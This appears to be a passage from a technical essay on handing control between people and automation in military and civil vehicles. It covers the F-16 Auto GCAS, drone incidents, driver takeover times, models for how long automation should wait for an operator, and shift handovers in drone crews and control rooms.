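The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is designed to take control from a pilot who is about to fly a working aircraft into the ground, then return control a few seconds later. The pilot may have lost consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented or concentrated too long on a target. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says that such crashes account for 75% of F-16 fatalities.

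The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system acts when a collision is imminent, rolling the wings level and pulling up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it.

The system's designers ranked their goals as doing no harm, then not impeding the pilot, then preventing collisions. Fighter pilots fly low and dive at the ground as part of their job, and they might switch off a system that kept interrupting them. Airman Magazine's *Point of Recovery* includes the rule that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground.

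A late trigger also helps the system tell a dangerous dive from an intended one. Five seconds before the last moment when the aircraft can still recover, the pilot may be planning to pull up. A pilot who hasn't pulled up by that last moment is probably unable to do so or unaware of the danger. The system therefore doesn't have to diagnose the pilot's condition, which is much harder than calculating a flight path.

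The last safe height depends heavily on speed. For an aircraft diving at an angle γ and speed V, the height lost in a pull-up at constant speed is roughly

h = V²(1 − cos γ) / a

where a is the acceleration that bends the path upwards. A 5 g pull leaves about 4 g for this, or 40 m/s², since gravity takes up most of the rest. In a 45-degree dive at 200 m/s the aircraft loses about 290 metres, and at 300 m/s about 660, before allowing for the time needed to roll level. A fixed minimum height would therefore be too low for fast dives or a nuisance in slow ones.

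Real recoveries also started at different heights. Popular Science reports two over the Nevada Test and Training Range in which the pilots had lost consciousness. The system activated at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one and 4,000 in the other. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with the recovery. In each case, the pilot and the automation were briefly flying the aircraft at the same time, which did no harm because both were pulling up.

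Returning control to the pilot is harder than taking it, because the pilot may have been unconscious a few seconds earlier. A tone or display message can tell the pilot that the manoeuvre is over, but it can't show whether the pilot is fit to fly. If the pilot of an F-16 is still unconscious after the manoeuvre, nobody is choosing the aircraft's course. Auto GCAS, the aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system, gives the pilot time to regain consciousness and can presumably act again if the aircraft starts another dangerous dive.

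The US Air Force began installing Auto GCAS on its F-16 Block 40 and 50 aircraft in September 2014, after the 416th Flight Test Squadron had tested it at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes the squadron's meeting with a trainee whom the system had saved. According to Nellis Air Force Base's *Point of recovery*, the trainee passed out in May 2016, and the aircraft began an uncontrolled descent from 17,000 feet with its afterburner on. The system had already saved conscious pilots, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that early on it pulled an F-16 out of a steep strafing attack a split second before impact.

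Published totals of aircraft and pilots saved differ, probably because they come from different dates. The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and Lockheed Martin counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* gives the highest of these totals, 12 F-16s and three F-22s, which are larger fighters that also carry the system. Some of these cases are unusually convincing evidence for a safety device, because the pilot was unconscious in a steep dive and would almost certainly have died without it.

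The totals don't show how often the system pulled up unnecessarily or failed to prevent a crash. The laboratory also claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of the crashes it is designed for. If so, it would prevent about 74% (0.75 × 0.98) of all F-16 fatalities, but the 98% is an estimate from an organisation that helped develop the system.

### A drone that changed mode at its boundary

Automation can also take control when a vehicle leaves its permitted area. On 27 June 2023 a pilot was practising with a Malloy T150, a large cargo drone, over farmland at South Scarle, England. He was flying by hand in a mode that stabilised the drone but left him to control the throttle. A geofence, a virtual boundary stored in the system, limited the flight to a height of 40 metres and a radius of 300 metres. The crew had accepted these as standard dimensions without considering whether they suited the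 flight.

sUAS News' *UAS Malloy Aeronautics T150, Loss of control during flight mode changes* gives the sequence. The drone was climbing faster than the pilot expected, and his colleague at the ground station warned him in terms he did not immediately understand. When it passed the upper limit, it switched to an automatic mode for returning to its launch point. That mode began with a climb, even though the drone had just broken a height limit.

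The pilot instinctively reduced the throttle to stop the climb. When his colleague told him the mode had changed, he moved the selector back to manual with the throttle still low. The drone pitched and rolled steeply. He applied full throttle, which made it overcorrect and pitch to 85 degrees, and it fell from 37 metres. He tried another automatic mode, but the drone was now heading towards him, so he closed the throttle and let it hit the ground about 50 metres away, 12 seconds after it had crossed the boundary.

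While the automatic mode was flying, lowering the throttle did not stop the climb, but the lowered setting took effect as soon as the pilot returned to manual. The mismatch resembles the one at Nogales, except that this pilot had created it by responding to the automation. If the motors needed 50% throttle to hover and his lever was at 10%, switching to manual would immediately cut the commanded throttle by 40 percentage points.

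A lockout like the one Carrigan and colleagues recommended after Nogales could have blocked manual mode until the lever was near the current motor setting. Alternatively, the software could have gradually reduced the automation's share of control over a second or two and let the pilot skip the delay in an emergency.

The operator chose to stop using the manual mode. It also introduced standard phrases for the crew and started choosing a suitable geofence for each flight (AAIB, 2024). The AAIB made a recommendation to the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, which had authorised the operation even though the safety case lacked procedures for a geofence breach.

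### Should the pilot always win?

The Nagoya accident seems to only partly support the view, which many pilots would share, that the person should win any conflict with the automation. If Airbus's modification had been installed, the autopilots would have switched off when the first officer pushed against them. But he was already overpowering them on the elevator, and that was how the aircraft got into trouble. The autopilots were off for the last 56 seconds, and the crew still could not regain control in time.

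At Nagoya, it might have been safer for the first officer to give way to the autopilots. They were commanding a climb away from the ground, which is a normal response to an approach that has gone wrong. If he had stopped pushing against them when they engaged, they would probably have flown a routine go-around, and the crew could then have made another approach.

The rule works less well with Auto GCAS, because an unconscious pilot gives no meaningful commands to prioritize and a disoriented pilot may be steering into the ground. In June 2020 an F-22 pilot over Alaska became disoriented and lost control, and EurAsian Times reports that the US Air Force credits the system with saving him. If any movement of the stick had cancelled the recovery, he might have cancelled it by accident. Inagaki and Sheridan had this kind of case in mind when they argued that a machine should sometimes be allowed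 to start a transfer of control.

Auto GCAS still lets the pilot override it. A disoriented pilot might do so by mistake, but the risk is worth accepting because the terrain map or the aircraft's position could be wrong, and a sudden 5 g pull near other aircraft could cause an accident. An override works best as a deliberate action that a confused pilot is unlikely to take by reflex, such as pressing a dedicated switch. The crew at Nagoya instead needed an override that responded to force on the controls, because they were already pushing hard and did not think of disconnecting the autopilot until late.

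Auto GCAS can reasonably resist the stick for a few seconds because it makes one short manoeuvre when almost no time is left. An autopilot on an approach can act for minutes, and a sustained push against it is strong evidence that the pilot disagrees. The autopilot should then give up every surface that controls pitch, before it has trimmed far, and announce the handover. An unannounced handover could repeat the silent disengagement on Aeroflot 593.

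A pilot who takes control from the automation must receive an aircraft that he can fly. The T150's pilot got full authority as soon as he moved the switch, but the throttle was in a position that made the drone uncontrollable. At Nagoya, the first officer regained control of the stabiliser when it was at its nose-up limit. In both cases, the system could have compared the pilot's current inputs with those needed to keep the aircraft level, and warned him of the difference before handing over control.

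## When to hand over: time budgets, workload and mission events

A handover can fail because it comes at the wrong moment, even if control passes to the right station, every lever is matched and everyone agrees on who has control. The time budget is the time between the request to take over and the moment when control is needed. Within it, the person taking over has to look at the right display, understand what the vehicle is doing, choose an action and carry it out, while dealing with anything else that happens, such as a radio call, a new target or trouble with a second vehicle.

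### A five-second budget off Singapore

On 19 February 2024, a civil drone on a demonstration flight near Sentosa Island, Singapore, signalled its pilot to take over within five seconds. The six-rotor drone was flying a set route automatically, 50 metres above the sea and out of the pilot's sight. SKYbrary's *UAV, near Sentosa Island, Singapore, 2024* summarises the findings of Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau.

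About eight minutes after takeoff, one of the drone's two satellite-navigation receivers reported a latitude of about 130 degrees. Latitudes stop at 90, but the flight software did not check for impossible values. It calculated that the receivers disagreed by almost 10 kilometres, sounded an alert and displayed "POSITION X-CHECK FAIL". The drone then hovered for five seconds so that the pilot could select the "Hover-Manual" mode. He did not, so the drone began an automatic vertical landing, came down on the sea and sank.

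The pilot had about 99 hours of experience with drones, 16 of them on this type. He had seen the message once before, during a preflight check. He said that it startled him, and that the drone was already sinking by the time he remembered what to do. Aviation Safety Network's *Incident ST Engineering Aerospace DrN-35LS, Monday 19 February 2024* gives a slightly different account, in which he tried to take over but carried out a wrong action. Both may be true, but a slow response calls for more time, while a wrong action calls for clearer instructions.

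The pilot had longer to respond than the five seconds the message stayed on the screen, because he could still have selected "Hover-Manual" during the descent. At 1 metre per second, for example, a 50-metre descent would have given him another 50 seconds. This seems to strengthen the case for clearer instructions. The message did not include the recommended action. The manufacturer had left such actions off the screen because long lists might clutter it. The operating company had compiled its own reference card, but it was on a separate laptop and the pilot did not consult it. The investigators doubted that anyone could have found the right entry in five seconds. But the right response was a single click, and naming it would have taken only one line on the screen.

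The investigators recommended more frequent refresher training, a review of which urgent actions pilots must memorise, and a way to make the recommended action readily available. The manufacturer also changed the software to reject impossible positions. This may be the most useful change, because the bad reading lasted only a moment and the drone probably never needed the pilot's help.

### How long drivers take

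Most measurements of takeover time come from civil research on self-driving cars that can ask the driver to take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on the subject in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. Definitions vary, and theirs is the time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, typically when the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10%.

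Liang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Zhang and colleagues, in which studies' mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Reports from four car manufacturers, covering 1,143 takeovers, give a much shorter average of 1.14 seconds. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the difference between real cars and simulators. Another likely reason is that manufacturers' test drivers are paid to watch the road.

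The traffic can matter more than what the driver was doing beforehand. An experiment by Körber and colleagues, which the review also covers, gave these mean takeover times for younger drivers:

| Traffic | No other task | Talking on the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 2.58 s | 2.76 s |
| Medium | 3.32 s | 3.70 s |
| Heavy | 3.52 s | 3.66 s |

Going from light to heavy traffic added about 0.9 seconds, while the phone conversation added 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. Someone on the phone can still look at the road, so a task that occupies the eyes might well add more.

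In two studies in the review, drivers took about the same time to put their hands back on the wheel in different scenarios, probably because the movement is mostly a reflex. Drivers then need more time to understand a more complex situation. A sensor that detects a hand on the controls therefore can't establish that the person is ready to use them.

### Why an average is a poor guide

If people took over in 2.7 seconds on average, a budget of 4 seconds might look comfortable. But takeover times are skewed, with many fast responses and a long tail of slow ones. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, is a convenient model for this. If the median time is m and the spread is σ, the chance that someone takes longer than a budget b is

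P(T > b) = 1 − Φ( ln(b/m) / σ )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Take m = 2.7 seconds and σ = 0.5, which are illustrative values.

| Budget | Share of people who miss it |
|---|---|
| 4 s | 22% |
| 8 s | 1.5% |
| 12 s | 0.14% |

More than one person in five misses the 4-second budget, although it is well above the average of about 3.1 seconds. The tail is also very sensitive to the spread. With the same median and σ = 0.7, the share who miss an 8-second budget rises from 1.5% to 6%. Even at 1.5%, a crew that receives 20 requests with an 8-second budget has a 26% chance of missing at least one.

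These figures count only the first input, and the driver then needs time to steer or brake. Liang and colleagues therefore divide the budget into two parts:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

In one cited study, a 4-second buffer was the shortest that kept collisions below a preset rate. If a manoeuvre needs those 4 seconds, an 8-second budget leaves only 4 for taking over, and the share of people who run out of time rises back to 22%.

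The model also has people take the same time whatever the budget, but they evidently hurry when they have to. In a study by Wu and colleagues, drivers took 2.07 seconds on average with a 3-second budget and 3.47 seconds with an 11-second one, so 22% may be too pessimistic for a 4-second budget. Hurrying can also leave drivers with low situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what is happening around them. Gold and colleagues found this even with 7 seconds, a common budget in this research.

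### Too little time and too much

Recommended budgets in the review's examples range from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues subtract takeover times from these budgets and get an average buffer of 6 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time. That figure needs some caution because it partly reflects which budgets researchers chose to test. In eight of the eleven studies Liang and colleagues list, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. A study that compares only 4 and 7 seconds can't show whether 10 would be better.

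A time budget can also be too long, because a driver who gets a request long before any problem is visible may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues conclude that outcomes improve as the budget grows beyond the takeover time, then get worse if it becomes unnecessarily long. They favour adaptive budgets, in which the car predicts how long a particular driver will need in a particular situation and adds a buffer. This is difficult because the prediction has to be right for the slow minority of drivers, whom the buffer is meant to protect.

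Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Your Interface, Your Control*, tested time budgets of 4, 8 and 12 seconds on 37 people in a driving simulator. The participants typed text or did a visual search task while the car drove itself through rural and urban scenes. When the car signalled them to take over, they pressed a red button on the steering wheel. The researchers recorded how quickly they pressed it, along with their driving performance, eye movements, brain activity and their own workload ratings.

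Based on their analyses, they recommend longer time budgets for non-hazardous events in complex surroundings and shorter ones for hazardous events in simple surroundings. They also suggest asking the driver to take over earlier in heavy traffic, whatever the car's speed, which fits Körber's result. Designers can follow this advice only when the car detects an event early enough to leave a choice about when to ask. If its sensors detect a fallen tree 60 metres ahead, the distance and the car's speed determine the budget. A button press can also overstate readiness, since someone can press a button by reflex before understanding the road situation.

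In this experiment, the car stopped driving itself when the time budget ran out, even if nobody had pressed the button. The resulting control gap is harmless in a simulator. In a companion study of warning displays, with 29 participants, the car instead braked to a halt before reaching the obstacle. For a real vehicle, what happens when the budget runs out matters at least as much as the budget's length, as the Singapore drone's landing on the sea showed.

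### From drivers to military crews

The general pattern probably carries over to military crews: some people will be much slower than average, a busy scene will slow everyone down, and a short time budget will lead to hurried actions. The times in seconds do not carry over, because a driver can look up and see the road, while a drone operator may have to find the right window on a screen, work out which way the camera is pointing, and learn how much fuel is left and where the aircraft is cleared to fly. Training should help pilots with responses they have practised, but it may not be enough, since the pilot off Singapore had also been trained for the message he received.

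Figures for flight are scarcer. The Aeroflot 593 investigators cited 10 or 11 seconds for readapting to the instruments after a long distraction. That is about four times the average for drivers, and it applies to pilots who were already in the cockpit.

Transmission delay also shortens a remote operator's time budget. Suppose an uncrewed truck travelling at 15 m/s detects a collapsed bridge 120 metres ahead, which it will reach in 8 seconds. Braking at 3 m/s² takes 15² / (2 × 3) = 37.5 metres, so the brakes must come on within 82.5 metres, or 5.5 seconds. If the data link takes half a second each way, the operator has 4.5 seconds to respond. In the lognormal model, about 15% of people would take longer than that, compared with 1.5% who would exceed the apparent budget of 8 seconds.

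If the truck had been travelling at 10 m/s, the operator would have 9.3 seconds by the same calculation, and only about 0.7% would be too late. Slowing down where a takeover is likely may therefore help more than any improvement to the alert. However, a truck under fire might be in more danger if it slowed down.

By contrast, a surveillance drone at high altitude can often fly straight for several minutes without harm, so the operator needs an explanation of the problem. An urgent alarm would only encourage a hasty response.

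### How long should automation wait for an answer?

Automation that hands a decision to a person needs a way to proceed if the person doesn't respond. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, objected to systems that hand over a decision once and then wait indefinitely, because this can leave the rest of the team waiting too. They proposed transfer-of-control strategies, which are planned sequences of actions that either pass the decision to someone else or rearrange the team's plans to allow more time for it. They used the approach in software assistants for a research group. If a user hadn't said whether he would be on time for a meeting, his assistant could ask him, postpone the meeting a little, ask again, and eventually decide for itself.

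The Singapore drone followed a very short strategy of this kind. It hovered to gain time, gave the pilot five seconds, and then decided to land.

A simple rule for how long to wait follows from comparing the benefit of one more moment with its cost. Suppose the operator has not answered by time t. The automation can decide now or wait a short time dt. The operator answers during that time with probability μdt, where μ is the response rate, and the operator's decision is better than the automation's by an amount Δ. Waiting costs c(t)dt, where c(t) is the rate at which the cost of delay is growing. The automation should keep waiting as long as

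μΔ > c(t)

The rule assumes that the operator is equally likely to answer in any given second, that the human decision keeps its advantage during the delay, and that the automation can decide at any moment. It also assumes that c(t) never falls. If it could fall, it might be worth waiting through a period when c(t) is high to reach one when it is low.

Suppose a drone finds its route blocked and asks its operator for a new one. The operator's route would be 120 seconds shorter than the automation's, so Δ = 120. The detour gets longer as the drone nears the blockage, and after t seconds of waiting, each further second adds 0.3t seconds to the flight. The automation should stop waiting when 0.3t reaches 120μ.

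| Operator's average response time | μ per second | Stop waiting after | Chance of an answer by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0.10 | 40 s | 98% |
| 20 s | 0.05 | 20 s | 63% |
| 50 s | 0.02 | 8 s | 15% |

The automation should wait the shortest time for the operator who is slowest to respond. Waiting up to 8 seconds for the slowest operator shortens flights by about 9 seconds on average, compared with deciding immediately. Waiting up to 50 seconds, that operator's average response time, lengthens them by about two minutes.

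The assumption of a constant response rate is the weakest, because silence can mean that the operator never noticed the request. Suppose one request in ten goes unnoticed, and the operator answers the others as quickly as the drivers in the lognormal model. After 10 seconds of silence, there is a 96% chance that the request went unnoticed. Waiting longer is then unlikely to get a response, so the automation should repeat the alert in another form or send the request to someone else.

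The rule also suggests that the Singapore drone landed too early. Hovering for another half-minute would have used only some battery power, while landing meant losing the whole aircraft. A drone without a reliable position estimate may drift, as this one did, which was a reason to land. But over open water, a little drift seems acceptable for a better chance of an answer.

### Putting a price on the switch

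The waiting rule assigns no penalty to the transfer itself. In *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) add a penalty for switching to represent the person's mental effort and the risk of the transition. In their model, a human and an automated controller take turns controlling one vehicle, and both act to minimise the same objective function.

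Let D be the expected future cost under automation minus the expected future cost under human control, so that a positive D favours human control. Taking part in a switch has a cost of h for the human and a for the automation. The human outranks the automation, which can take control only if the human agrees. The human can attempt an override without the automation's agreement, and the override takes effect with probability p. Banik and Hovakimyan use p to represent how inclined the human is to step in, and an alert operator has a higher p than a tired one.

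If the human is in control, a handoff to automation costs h + a, so it is worthwhile only when automation is cheaper by at least that much. If automation is in control, an attempted override costs h and yields an expected benefit of pD, so it pays when

D ≥ h/p

The two can also agree on a handoff to the human, which is certain to succeed but costs h + a. This beats an override when (1 − p)D is greater than a. An override is therefore the best choice when D lies between h/p and a/(1 − p), and this range exists only if

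p ≥ h/(h + a)

Banik and Hovakimyan set h at 0.3 and a at 0.2, which makes the threshold 0.6. For an attentive operator with p = 0.7, an override is worthwhile when D is between 0.43 and 0.67, and an agreed handoff is worthwhile above 0.67. Automation gets control back only when its cost is lower by 0.5 (D = −0.5). The gap between 0.43 and −0.5 stops control from switching back and forth over small changes in D.

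For an inattentive operator with p = 0.3, the rule as explained in the paper leaves automation in control until D reaches h/p, which is 1.0. Yet by the paper's own costs, an agreed handoff is worthwhile as soon as D exceeds h + a, which is 0.5. The rule therefore seems to delay the handoff too long when the operator is unlikely to step in unasked. It would be more sensible for automation to ask for help earlier when its operator is inattentive.

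The evidence so far is a simulation in which a small drone with four rotors descends to a target height, moving only up and down. A second control program stands in for the human, with a value of p that the researchers chose for each phase. Over 1,000 runs the average costs were:

| Strategy | Total cost | Switches per run | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banik and Hovakimyan's rule | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |
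| Always human | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Always automation | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Human whenever the error is large | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |

In the paper's results, the new rule has a 6% lower cost than constant human control and an 11% lower cost than constant automation, but the paper's conclusion gives these reductions as 35% and 47%.

The last strategy, which many designers would try first, did worst. Poor timing seems a better explanation than the unnecessary transitions Banik and Hovakimyan suggest, because the strategy switched only about half as often as their rule.

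Each run lasts three seconds, roughly the time an average driver needs for a first conscious input, so no real person could take part in nearly two switches in that time. The simulation shows that the mathematics works when the costs and the person's behaviour are known, and Banik and Hovakimyan say that tests with real people are still to come. The human's higher rank is also a limitation, because an unconscious pilot could not agree to give up control and would therefore keep it. The model as it stands would rule out a system like Auto GCAS.

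### Waiting for a break in the work

People cope better with an interruption between tasks than in the middle of one. *If Not Now, When?* (Adamczyk and Bailey, 2004) found that the timing of interruptions during ordinary computer work affected how annoyed and frustrated people became. For an operator taking over a vehicle, a break between tasks would come after sending a report or finishing a search area. Annoyance during computer work is weak evidence about performance in a control station, but operators should also handle an interruption better at these moments because they have less to hold in mind.

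Breaks don't arrive on demand, so somebody has to decide how long to wait for one. The waiting rule applies here too, with μ as the rate at which breaks occur and Δ as the benefit of handing over at one. Suppose breaks come every 40 seconds on average, and handing over at a break saves 80 seconds of confusion and repeated work. Then μΔ = 80/40 = 2, so waiting is worthwhile while each second of delay does less harm than 2 seconds of confusion and repeated work. This is usually true of a planned change of controller, but not when an aircraft's engine is failing.

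### Automation that steps in when workload rises

A more ambitious idea is to let the system measure the operator's workload and take over a task when the workload gets too high. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser (2009) tested a version of this in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*. Their participants ran a simulated reconnaissance mission with air and ground vehicles, in which they had to identify targets, plan routes, answer radio messages and notice changes on a map. In one condition, they did everything themselves. In another, software always helped them recognise targets. In the third, the software switched on only if the participant had been missing too many changes on the map.

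Both kinds of help improved change detection and lowered workload, and help that depended on the participant's performance had larger effects than constant help. This is encouraging because the task resembles military work more closely than driving does. But handing over target recognition is less risky than handing over a vehicle, since no vehicle is left without a controller if the software starts or stops at an awkward moment.

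Handing over the vehicle itself is riskier, because a trigger based on workload adds a transfer just when the operator has the least attention to spare. Suppose an operator is using 85% of their capacity when the system offers to take over the steering. Steering uses 30 of those points, but checking settings and confirming the transfer adds 20 points for ten seconds. Workload rises to 105% before it falls to 55%. During those ten seconds, the operator is likely to skip something, and it may well be the check. A handover procedure competed for the Helios pilot's attention in this way.

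A trigger at 70% would keep the peak at 90%, but would cause more transfers that turn out to be unnecessary. The system also needs a rule for giving the task back. If it returns the steering whenever workload is below 60%, it will do so as soon as the transfer is complete, because the operator is then at 55%. Workload will rise to 85% again and trigger another transfer. To prevent this cycle, the gap between the two thresholds has to be larger than the 30 points by which a transfer lowers workload, for example 85% and 50%.

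People also hand over control at difficult moments without any software involved. The captain of the *John S. McCain* split the helmsman's duties in a crowded strait because the helmsman was struggling. Triggers based on a vehicle's position can have the same effect. The drone in the AAIB's South Scarle investigation changed mode when it exceeded its height limit, so the change was bound to come when the flight was already going wrong.

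Military crews often know in advance when a busy period will come, which gives them an advantage over drivers. The mission plan gives the time of a border crossing or of arrival over a target. If a handover takes three minutes and the new operator needs five more to settle in, a crew expecting a peak at 14:00 can begin at 13:50 and have two minutes in reserve. If the target appears early, at 13:51, the crew needs a quick way to cancel the handover and leave control where it was.

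## Crew shift handovers in drone operations and control rooms

Large drones can fly for longer than a crew can safely work, so one flight may need several crews. Each new crew starts out knowing less about the aircraft than the crew that is leaving. Even when a crew has set aside ten quiet minutes for the handover, it still has to decide what to say.

### From launch to landing

The US Air Force has traditionally flown the MQ-9 with two kinds of crew. According to the service's *MQ-9—Operations Procedures* (2023), a launch and recovery crew at a forward base controls takeoff over a direct radio link. A mission crew, usually elsewhere, takes over after takeoff, carries out the mission and hands the aircraft back for landing. A flight with three successive mission crews has four handovers. The first and last move control between stations, while the middle two may only change the people at a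 console.

Another manual, Air Combat Command's *RQ-4—Operations Procedures* (2026), covers the Global Hawk, a high-altitude surveillance drone. The launch pilot stays in command until the crews complete a "Ground Station Handoff" checklist, and the recovery pilot takes command when they complete the same checklist at the end of the flight. Responsibility (R) therefore changes when the crews finish the handoff, whereas in the invented drone story at the start it changed at 14:00 whether or not anyone was ready.

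The MQ-9 manual classifies the handoff between launch and mission crews as a critical phase of flight, like takeoff and landing. Someone must therefore occupy the second seat, where the sensor operator runs the camera. The crew must also discuss only flight-critical information, so any long briefing has to come earlier.

Crews pass on information about faults separately from control of the aircraft. The launch pilot reads the aircraft's maintenance forms and tells the mission pilot about open faults. Mission crews then record new faults in an electronic log, or report them to the launch and recovery pilot if there is no log.

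Some of these handovers are becoming unnecessary. The 2023 manual describes a gradual move to automatic takeoff and landing, which a mission crew can command by satellite. The flight with three mission crews would then have two handovers instead of four. If each has a 1% chance of a misunderstanding, the chance of at least one falls from 3.9% to 2.0%. However, a launch and recovery pilot must still review the forms and pass on the faults, even if that pilot never flies the aircraft. Crews could easily pay less attention to that conversation once no transfer of control depends on it.

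### What the incoming pilot needs to know

Before a Global Hawk crew goes on shift, the squadron's operations centre updates it. Each member then gets a briefing from the person they are replacing. Air Combat Command gives the outgoing pilot a guide of more than 40 items that covers most of what a good briefing needs.

| What to pass on | Items in the pilots' guides | What may happen without it |
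|---|---|---|
| State of the aircraft | Fuel, data links, navigation quality | The new pilot plans a route the fuel won't cover |
| Modes | Steering modes, override commands | A familiar command has an unexpected effect |
| Faults | Faults and their trends | A worsening fault looks like a new, minor one |
| Intent | Mission highlights, targets, collection plan | The crew keeps to a plan that has lost its purpose |
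| Unfinished actions | No line of their own | Nobody finishes them |
| Pending permissions | Current clearance and approved extensions, but no line for unanswered requests | An answer arrives and nobody knows what it refers to |
| What to expect | Weather, threats, time to leave the area, lost-link plan | The crew has to work out a response from scratch |

An outgoing pilot can mention unfinished actions under "comments and questions", but a tired person may not think of them without a prompt. The sensor operator's guide does better, with separate lines for completed and remaining targets. Units may add to the guides, and one line headed "waiting for" would fill both gaps in the pilot's. (A permission to fire that is still open at a crew change also raises questions of responsibility.)

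The incoming pilot has a separate guide, mostly checks and settings. One item is to set the lost-link timer as required, which might have caught the timer that Hobbs's pilot had extended to almost the whole mission. Another is to set altitude hold again, unless the pilot wants the aircraft to climb gradually as it burns fuel. The crew of Flight 401 believed altitude hold was on when it was off. Setting it again takes a moment and works even if the outgoing pilot is wrong about the mode.

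Relying on someone else's preparation is risky, as the Reaper crash of December 2012 showed. Under the 2023 MQ-9 manual, crews should avoid setting up a cockpit for someone else where possible. Squadron commanders can allow it, but the pilot who gains control remains responsible for every checklist item, including those reported as done.

### The missing valve on Piper Alpha

The best-known case of unfinished work being overlooked at a shift change is civilian. On 6 July 1988, maintenance workers on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, removed a safety valve from a pump's pipework. They closed the opening with a metal plate and did not refit the valve before the day shift ended.

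That evening the platform's other pump of the same kind stopped, and the night shift couldn't restart it. The operators knew that the first pump's planned overhaul had not begun, so they decided to bring it back into use. They did not know about the valve, which had a separate work permit. Lord Cullen's public inquiry concluded that flammable liquid had most probably leaked from the plate and caused the first explosion. The disaster killed 167 people.

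The day shift had recorded the job, but the record did not reach the people about to start the pump. They would have been more likely to see a warning tag on the pump's controls. The equivalent for a drone is a note that appears when a pilot selects the affected function, since a pilot in a hurry is unlikely to search eight hours of log entries first.

### Saying who has control

Pilots who share a cockpit use a short spoken exchange to pass control. An older training text for a two-seat propeller aircraft, the U.S. Navy's *T-34C Contact*, gives this wording:

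1. The pilot taking control says, "I have the controls."
2. The pilot giving it up answers, "Roger, you have the controls."
3. The first pilot confirms, "Roger, I have the controls."

The text tells pilots to say "controls" instead of "it" or "aircraft". A drone crew might need to be more specific, because the camera has controls too. The crew of the *John S. McCain* meant to transfer only the throttles to another station but transferred the steering as well.

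Under the U.S. Navy rule, control transfers only when the pilots complete all three steps, so a student who feels the instructor's hand on the stick during a landing still has control and should keep flying.

This default makes a misheard exchange less dangerous. If the pilot taking control doesn't hear the second line, they don't say the third, and the original pilot keeps flying. If the third line goes unheard, the original pilot also keeps flying, but the other pilot believes they have control too, so both pilots are flying instead of neither. In a shared cockpit, they will probably feel this through the stick and ask who has control.

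The FAA has a similar three-step exchange for civil flying. According to the magazine Flying, the FAA says accidents have followed misunderstandings about who had control. The magazine Aviation Safety says corporate and airline operators typically have similar procedures.

For a drone, the exchange makes the pilots' beliefs (the Bs) agree but can't establish which station is controlling the aircraft (A). That was the problem in the invented drone story. Air Combat Command requires a new pilot in command to ensure a "positive handoff", but that rule does not prescribe the words. Crews changing stations would do well to add a fourth line, in which the new pilot reads out the controlling station from the aircraft's own status report. The three lines are enough when the new pilot takes over at the same console.

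### Handovers in four control rooms

Control rooms that run around the clock have had to solve the same problem. In *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004) compared four civil workplaces using notes from earlier field studies. They listed 21 handover strategies, and the original observers searched their notes for evidence of each.

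| Workplace | Hours of observation | Typical length of a handover |
|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle mission control | 67 | 10 minutes |
| Nuclear power plants | 177 | 10–15 minutes |
| Railway dispatch centre | 60 | 5–10 minutes |
| Ambulance dispatch centre | 118 | 1–5 minutes |

Nineteen of the 21 strategies were used in at least one workplace. In all four workplaces, people handed over face to face and the newcomer could ask questions. They put off other tasks until the briefing was over, except for monitoring the displays and audio channels. The outgoing person stayed responsible until the briefing ended. The newcomer then took the seat at the desk or began answering calls, so everyone could see the change. An ambulance dispatcher said that plugging in a headset too early was "almost insulting", because it was a sign of taking over.

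Mission control's handovers were more thorough than the others. Before the handover, outgoing controllers wrote a one-paragraph summary of the shift. They also explained their position on decisions that might come up again. In one case, the outgoing controller thought that a power unit with a hydraulic leak should be off when the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere. Knowing the reasoning, the new controller could defend that recommendation if somebody reopened the question. The two then worked side by side for an hour so that the outgoing controller could correct any misunderstanding.

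Incoming staff also checked for mistakes. In 16 mission control handovers, they asked 75 questions, eight of them to detect errors, such as "Do you know that for sure?" This fits the case of Hobbs's pilot, whose handover exposed a lost-link procedure that led into terrain.

Patterson and colleagues did not observe the other two strategies, reading information back and covering topics in the same order every time. Their absence is surprising because both are standard advice, but it doesn't show that they are useless. The observers had collected their notes for other purposes and could have missed either strategy. The list of strategies also came partly from earlier research in mission control, which may help explain why so many of them were found there. Most importantly, the study did not test whether any of the strategies prevents mistakes.

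### Tired crews

The people giving and receiving these briefings are often tired. In *A Resurvey of Shift Work-Related Fatigue in MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aircraft System*, Tvaryanas, Platte and colleagues (2008) surveyed Predator crews for a second time. The first survey had found significantly more fatigue, emotional exhaustion and burnout among them than among crews of other heavily used aircraft. Commanders had changed parts of the shift schedule between the two surveys.

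Air & Space Forces Magazine's *To Sleep, Perchance To Dream* reports that the results of the second survey, in December 2006, were "essentially unchanged". Nearly 50% of the crew members had a level of daily sleepiness that could be expected to harm their performance and safety. The report identified a shortage of people, not the shift pattern, as the root problem.

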